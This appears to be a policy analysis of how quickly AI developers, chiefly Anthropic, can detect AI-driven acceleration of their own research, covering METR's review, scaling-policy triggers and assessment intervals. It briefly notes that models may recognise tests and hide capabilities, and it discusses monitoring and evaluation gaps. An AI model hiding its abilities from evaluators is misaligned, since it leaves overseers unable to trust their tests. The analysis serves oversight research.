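In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration and was not close to replacing its research staff. Later estimates moved closer to the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's November estimate was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Going from 1.7 to 1.9 increases the lead time lost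 to any given delay by more than a quarter.

As of early November, Anthropic had announced only that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's central estimate is that progress has sped up by a factor of just under two, but its confidence interval extends to 2.8, and the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, although Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in that conclusion. On balance, the policy's wording supports Cotra's view, unless Anthropic has evidence that the pace is about to fall or used a faster baseline than METR did.

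Low expectations caused some of the delay. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. With the errors assumed above, a speed-up that small would take 11 to 21 months to show in the index, so someone who expected it would have had little reason to look for a clear signal within the year.

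Progress quickened around October 2025, the first strong public sign came in April 2026, and METR published its estimate on 5 November 2026. The delay d was therefore about six months for someone who changed plans in April and about 13 months for someone who waited for METR's estimate. At a steady multiplier of 1.9, these delays shorten the warning by 5.4 and 11.7 months. The loss due to AI was probably smaller, because other factors likely influenced the acceleration in late 2025, according to METR's view as reported in Bot Mutiny.

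### Getting the finding to those who decide

Under Anthropic's policy, staff experts draft the risk report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They promptly share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. This gives people who have noticed faster progress in their own work a chance to object if the report missed it.

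An outside review can be out of date by the time it is finished. METR officially began its review of the February report on 6 March and delivered the final version to Anthropic on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

The gap was longer for the August report. METR judged that Anthropic's models as of 15 July may already have crossed the early warning threshold, but it published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later. At 1.9 times the old pace, that wait alone reduces lead time by more than three months for anyone relying on the published review. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October.

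Anthropic's managers didn't have to wait for publication, since METR was working with them, but regulators and other companies did unless they had another source.

Anthropic's policy also requires a full external review of a report if it covers a model that the company has judged to cross the automated research threshold and if the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model has crossed the threshold, this requirement doesn't apply, even though a reviewer would need to check that conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review, and Anthropic can arrange one voluntarily, as it did with METR.

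### Earlier signs

A developer can look for faster progress before benchmark scores rise above their trend. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over research, how fast AI is improving and how well people oversee the work. The table lists the measures most likely to reveal faster progress early. The middle column is an inference from how each measure works.

| Measure | When it could reveal a change | Main weakness |
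|---|---|---|
| Results on AI research tasks | When a model finishes training, before staff rely on it | Current tests mostly cover software engineering and soon become too easy |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Before the next large model, if the developer uses smaller training runs | Better data or larger training runs can also explain a gain |
| How researchers spend their time | As soon as working habits change | Time spent says little about results, and priorities change for other reasons |
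| Share of compute that runs AI for internal use | As soon as use grows | Greater use need not mean faster progress |
| Staff surveys | Whenever the developer asks | Answers are subjective |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | When managers extend its permissions | Permissions show how far managers trust AI, not how much it achieves |

None of these measures gives m directly, but they shorten different parts of the delay. If researchers start spending their days checking AI's work instead of writing code, the developer can see this months before it trains a model that benefits from the change. Software that sorts on-screen activity into categories could collect the data, though staff may object to the surveillance.

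Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to measuring progress itself. The developer may have to train extra models it doesn't plan to use, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that estimates from existing training runs would already help. The measure's limitation is that the compute needed to reach an old level of performance can fall while the best achievable performance stays the same.

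The measures work best together. Heavier internal use of AI could just reflect lower prices. If researchers also start spending their time differently and the compute needed for a given score starts falling faster, a harmless explanation becomes much less likely. METR recommended similar leading indicators in its review of the February report, including algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the inputs to AI research.

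Headcount is easier to misread. A company that automates research might eventually need fewer researchers, but until then AI could make each researcher more valuable, so the company might hire more. A growing research staff is therefore not evidence that automation has stalled.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders mostly see released models, which may not reveal a speed-up. thezvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single jump and the pace otherwise staying the same. The unreleased models make that explanation untenable. An outside forecaster therefore has to wait for the developer to release or describe those models to recognise the speed-up, in addition to any delays inside the company.

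Inside access helped METR, but others could not check its work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, studied internal data and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR states that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

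Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would damage Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument for withholding research methods, but it is less convincing for totals such as the share of spending that goes to compute, because a competitor would learn much less from them. McCandlish also promised an analysis from Anthropic within weeks, including where the company stands against its policy.

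*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a compromise in which companies report sensitive measures to governments in confidence and governments publish, at most, industry totals. It suggests that the distribution of compute and compute's share of research spending are good candidates for this approach. Without such reports, outsiders can estimate the number of researchers from sources such as LinkedIn and, roughly, how companies use their compute. These estimates could give outsiders reason to ask about a speed-up, but couldn't establish its size.

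Evaluators based permanently inside a company could shorten the delay more. Anthropic has committed to hosting some, separately from METR's investigation. If they can test each model when its training ends and warn a regulator without waiting for a published report, the regulator would no longer depend on release dates. It would still lose lead time while evaluators tell a trend from noise (3.2 months with the errors assumed above), because unreleased models' scores are noisy too.

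## Setting the assessment interval

Part of the detection delay is the wait for the next assessment, which a developer can shorten by assessing more often. Anthropic has changed its assessment interval twice since 2023 and published its reasons both times. The calculations in this section are this report's own, though some start from figures in Anthropic's policies.

### The rules so far

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a full assessment after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. It also called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would need at least six times as much effective compute to reach a capability threshold.

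In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the assessment interval from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. At the time, Anthropic also admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late, though it thought the extra time had improved them. Some tests had left out basic ways to draw out a model's ability, such as having it reason step by step, and the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic removed the buffer from the policy because it did not think the science of testing could support a precise figure.

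Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold and six-month triggers and added that testing and the decision that follows should ideally take about a month.

Version 3.0 replaced both triggers in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with separate analyses in between for models that pose significantly greater risks. The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August, six months after the first. Since July, a report has only had to cover the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, because Anthropic wanted time to make the reports thorough without last-minute rewriting. Someone who relies on a report until the next one appears may therefore be using facts that are seven months old. This matters most for internal models, because Anthropic also publishes a system card when it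 releases a new model publicly.

Other developers began with similar triggers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for one at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents.

Governments have mostly based the interval on calendar time. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for updated reports on a developer's most capable models at least every six months. California's rule is more relevant here because research uplift comes from internal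 use. But a developer that has missed the capability would repeat the error in its summary to the state, and neither interval gets shorter when progress speeds up.

### Six months at double speed

At Anthropic's illustrative pace, effective compute grows ninefold per year. With a speed multiplier of m, it grows by a factor of 9^(mt/12) in t months.

Six months at the old pace bring a threefold rise, which is well within a sixfold buffer. At double the pace they bring a ninefold rise, so a model that passed its tests by exactly the required margin could have a successor well past the threshold before the next tests begin. If progress runs at m times the old pace, the six-month rise is 3^m, which reaches the sixfold limit when m is about 1.63. METR's estimate of m for Anthropic is 1.9, which is above that limit.

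The developer also keeps making progress while it tests. If testing takes a month, the buffer has to last seven months instead of six, and it fails at an m of 1.4.

| When a full test is due | Rise in effective compute by then, at the old pace | Rise by then, at double speed | m at which a sixfold buffer fails, with a month for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 |
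| Every six months | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.4 |
| Every fourfold rise | 4-fold | 4-fold | 2.2 |

The fourfold rise that triggers a test takes 7.6 months at the old pace and 3.8 months at double that pace. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic tested at the fourfold rise or after six months, whichever came first. If a developer does the same, the six-month limit sets the test date until m, the multiple of the old pace, reaches about 1.26, and the fourfold rise sets it after that. Such a policy would keep a model within the sixfold buffer up to an m of 2.2, as long as the fourfold rise was measured correctly.

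These limits depend on the ninefold figure, which is only an illustration. They also assume smooth growth, but capability rises in jumps as training runs finish. A large jump could use up the buffer at a lower m.

### Calendar triggers and capability triggers

A calendar trigger avoids measurement error because it requires no measurement, but it doesn't adjust to the pace of progress. A capability trigger does, but only if the developer measures all the relevant progress, including better algorithms. If the developer counts only training compute, and compute triples every year, a fourfold rise takes 15 months no matter how fast AI improves the algorithms.

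Anthropic's definition of effective compute in version 2.2 of its policy included algorithms, but it referred to the performance of a pretrained model, which has finished only the first and largest stage of training. The policy used calendar time for gains from fine-tuning and better prompting because Anthropic had no metric for them.

This could hide a speed-up completely. Suppose pretraining and the later work each contribute a threefold rise per year, and AI doubles the pace of the later work only. Overall progress goes from ninefold to 27-fold a year, so m is 1.5. But pretraining, the measured part, still triples each year, so the fourfold trigger is still 15 months away and the next test starts at the six-month limit. By the time the developer has finished a month of testing, effective compute has risen 6.8-fold, more than the buffer allows.

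A capability trigger can also fail together with the test it is supposed to bring forward. If a model performs below its true ability on benchmarks, perhaps because testers prompted it badly, the developer will underestimate the rise in capability and schedule the next test too late. A calendar trigger doesn't depend on benchmark results, so it is sensible to use both triggers and test at whichever comes first. Anthropic's current policy still requires a risk report every three to six months, but no longer requires a full assessment when measured capability rises by a set amount.

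### Whether frequent tests are worse tests

Anthropic's reason for abandoning the three-month cycle is a serious objection to frequent testing, because a rushed team may miss a capability that a careful team would find.

Suppose each assessment catches the missed capability with probability q, and that the result of one assessment doesn't affect the next. If the speed-up starts at a random time, the first assessment comes after half an interval on average. Each miss then adds a whole interval, and the average number of misses is 1/q − 1. The mean delay is therefore

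interval × (1/q − 1/2).

Careful six-monthly tests with a q of 0.9 take 3.7 months on average to catch the capability. Rushed quarterly tests with a q of 0.5 take 4.5 months, so in this case Anthropic would be right to test less often. The two schedules break even if the quarterly tests have a q of 0.58, so doubling the frequency is worthwhile even if it makes the tests considerably worse, but not if it lowers q to 0.5.

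A planner usually has a deadline, so the chance of detecting the capability in time matters as well as the mean delay. The table gives this chance for each schedule.

| Schedule | Caught within 3 months | Caught within 6 months | Caught within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months, q = 0.9 | 45% | 90% | 99% |
| Every three months, q = 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| Every three months, q = 0.58 | 58% | 82% | 97% |

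If someone must notice the capability within three months for safeguards to be ready on time, the rushed quarterly tests do slightly better than the careful ones, because half the time the careful team doesn't test before the deadline. With a six-month deadline, the careful tests do much better.

A developer can also combine the two. If it runs a careful test every six months and a quick one halfway between them, with q at 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, the mean delay falls to 2.6 months. This is shorter than under either schedule alone, and the careful team still has six months for each round. Version 2.2 similarly used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed comprehensive testing, but a model that seemed not to have improved enough required no further testing until the six months were up. Quick tests are safer if they can bring a full assessment forward but can't delay it.

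### When every test has the same flaw

All of these figures assume that an April assessment has an independent chance of detecting a capability missed in January. That assumption is often wrong, because repeated assessments can share the same flaws. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Repeating the same survey with the same staff every quarter would not fix these problems.

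Suppose that 20 per cent of missed capabilities are of a kind that the tests cannot find. The developer will then never catch more than 80 per cent, however often it repeats the tests. A planner who treats repeated tests as independent, with a q of 0.8, would expect to catch 96 per cent after two rounds and over 99 per cent after three.

Anthropic's August risk report lists several limitations that could recur in this way. Models may recognise tests more often and have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. Changing the method between assessments addresses such flaws better than shortening the interval does. A developer could follow a benchmark with a controlled trial or have outsiders design every other assessment. The roughly annual outside review that Anthropic's policy requires doesn't address these flaws, because it checks whether the company followed its procedures,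 not whether its conclusions were right.

The standard of proof also affects how often a capability is missed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Under version 3.4, the automated research threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its conditions hold. Anthropic therefore no longer has to treat an inconclusive test as a crossing, though the newer wording is still fairly cautious because it lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it only expects.

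### Choosing the interval

To choose an interval, a planner can start from the longest tolerable delay, T/m − P, where T is the planned time to the next threshold and P is the time needed to prepare safeguards. The steps are as follows.

1. Take the largest m that the evidence does not exclude. For Anthropic, 80,000 Hours reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3, so a cautious planner would use 3.
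2. Divide T by that m, then subtract P and the fixed delays, f. These include the time to run the tests, reach a decision and inform the people responsible, plus any wait for a trend to stand out from noisy scores.
3. Divide the remainder by the number of tests that should take place before it is too late. This gives the interval.
4. Add triggers for events that could change the pace between assessments, above all the arrival of a new internal model.
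5. Estimate the pace again at every assessment, against the same baseline period, and repeat the calculation.

If a threshold is 36 months away at the old pace, an m of 3 brings it to 12 months. With six months for preparation and two for fixed delays, four months remain, so the developer has to test at least every four months. That allows for only one test, so a developer that wants a second chance to catch the capability has to test every two months. At a q of 0.9, the second test reduces the chance of a miss from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, provided the tests don't have the same flaw.

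The table gives the longest interval in months with a P of six, an f of two and a single test.

| Planned time to the threshold (T) | m = 1 | m = 1.5 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 16 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 36 months | 28 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| 48 months | 40 | 24 | 16 | 8 |

Planning cautiously requires little extra testing when the threshold is distant. If the threshold is 48 months away, a developer who plans for an m of 3 needs to test only every eight months, and most developers already test more often than that. For the same m, no schedule is frequent enough if the threshold is 24 months away.

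The interval also shrinks as the threshold approaches, even if nothing speeds up. When the developer tests after the first four months, the threshold is 32 months away at the old pace. The same calculation then gives an interval of 2.7 months, followed by one of 1.8 months. The interval reaches zero when the threshold is m(P + f) months away, which is 24 months in this example. After that, a threefold speed-up would leave too little time for preparation even if the developer tested every day. The developer has to start preparing safeguards by that point, whether or not any test has found a speed-up. Preparing early reduces P, which makes a workable interval possible again.

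Similarly, if a model fell just short of a threshold, Version 2.2 let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. The policy also called for testers to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next round. These forecasts would be an easy way to check the pace of improvement. If results exceed them in several domains at once, the developer has a reason to bring the next assessment forward, even if it does not yet know what caused the improvement.

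The procedure is only as reliable as its estimate of T. If the threshold might be 24 or 48 months away, planning for the average implies more precision than the estimate has. The planner should use the shorter time, for the same reason they should use the larger m.

### Triggers for internal models

An internal model can speed up research as soon as its training ends, so a fixed assessment schedule is a poor fit. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and all three could have been completed between two six-monthly reports.

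Version 3.4 sets a 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model, but the deadline never starts if the capability is missed. It would be safer to start it at an event that nobody has to interpret, such as the end of a training run or the first day research staff can use the model.

One of the policy's provisions comes close to this by requiring Anthropic, at a minimum, to count an internal model as posing significantly greater risks if the company deploys it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But such deployment may happen late, because a model could double the pace of progress without ever working autonomously. According to The Indian Express, METR found that people remain in control of Anthropic's research and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as an assistant.

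Another option is to wait before using a new model in research. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including limits on how fast AI can improve its successors. Anthropic immediately adopted a small version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for a law, along with mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

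Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he calls an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Even then, the waits would total only 84 days. The rule would slow development by less than that, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

The wait is more useful as a time for testing. If the developer finishes its assessment before researchers start using the model, and the assessment detects the capability, the developer knows about that model's contribution to the pace from the start. Fourteen days is about half the month that version 2.2 allowed for testing and a decision, so Anthropic would have to either rush, which it tried to stop doing in 2024, or start using the model before it had the results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave enough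 time for a thorough assessment and some disagreement about what the results mean.

### The cost of false alarms

More frequent tests produce more false alarms. If chance alone sets off an alarm in one test out of 44, as with the two-standard-error rule for benchmark scores, a developer that tests every six months has about a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm each year. With quarterly tests the chance is 9 per cent, and with monthly tests it is 24 per cent. (This overstates the difference somewhat, because tests a month apart often cover the same models and share the same errors.)

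The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. If it runs an extra test, it uses a few weeks of staff time and learns something from the test. Halting AI-assisted research unnecessarily does much more harm, and staff may be slower to believe the next alarm.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, argues for taking these drawbacks seriously. The author supports laws to keep people in control of AI development but worries that fear of self-improving AI is producing policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as harmful, even though the practice is long-standing. Such policies could slow economic growth and weaken the United States against its competitors. The post also reports that other researchers doubt METR's finding, objecting that Anthropic redacted too much of the evidence and that its spending on compute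 is growing even faster than its capabilities.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but spending on compute for experiments could have contributed. If experiments explain more of the acceleration than METR believes, restricting the use of AI in research would achieve less than expected. The later thresholds would still arrive early, so the developer would still need to test and prepare its safeguards sooner.

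A weak signal that a model can automate AI research should be enough to bring the next assessment forward, because an extra test takes few resources. Only stronger evidence, preferably from a different method, should lead to a halt. If two independent methods each give a false alarm one time in six, both will do so only one time in 36. Waiting for the second test delays any halt, though, so the developer should start preparing safeguards after the first alarm.

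### What happens after detection

Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" instead of observations of current models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

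The distinction affects what Anthropic has to do next. The policy requires external review when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and a determination about expected models doesn't clearly meet that condition. But an early declaration gives the company more time to prepare safeguards.

In Version 3.4, Anthropic plans to have several measures in place at the threshold, including unusually ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, seven months before it declared that it had met the threshold. It was right to launch them first because a doubled pace leaves little time for preparation, although finishing them is much harder than launching them.

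The company is less certain to slow down as well. Under version 2.2, if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, the company would pause training of any model at least as capable until that security was in place. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the February 2026 rewrite ended this approach, and that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

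The current policy commits Anthropic to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but this commitment ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It must then match their level of safety. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will rarely know enough about its competitors to be sure that either situation applies. It may also pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

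Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that if one company pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace. This concern is reasonable, but it makes the response to a missed capability hard to predict. thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy is a plan and not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust the company's judgement.

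Developers have slowed down, but not by much. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face hack, not after a finding about the pace of research. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a statement by Amodei quoted by Common Dreams.

A six-week pause in pretraining is short compared with the progress already made. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace and moved almost 12 months ahead of its earlier trend. A complete halt in progress would reduce that lead by one month for every month it lasted, so six weeks would reduce it by about a month and a half at most. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because staff can keep improving existing models and looking for better algorithms while pretraining is paused.

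How often a developer tests should also depend on its willingness to slow down. If it can return to the old pace after detection, the longest interval between tests becomes (T − P)/m − f instead of T/m − P − f. If the threshold is 36 months away, m is 3, preparation takes six months and fixed delays total two months, a developer that can slow down can test every eight months, while one that can't has to test every four. In this example, Anthropic's six-month maximum between risk reports would be short enough if the company were certain to slow down, but two months too long if it were not.
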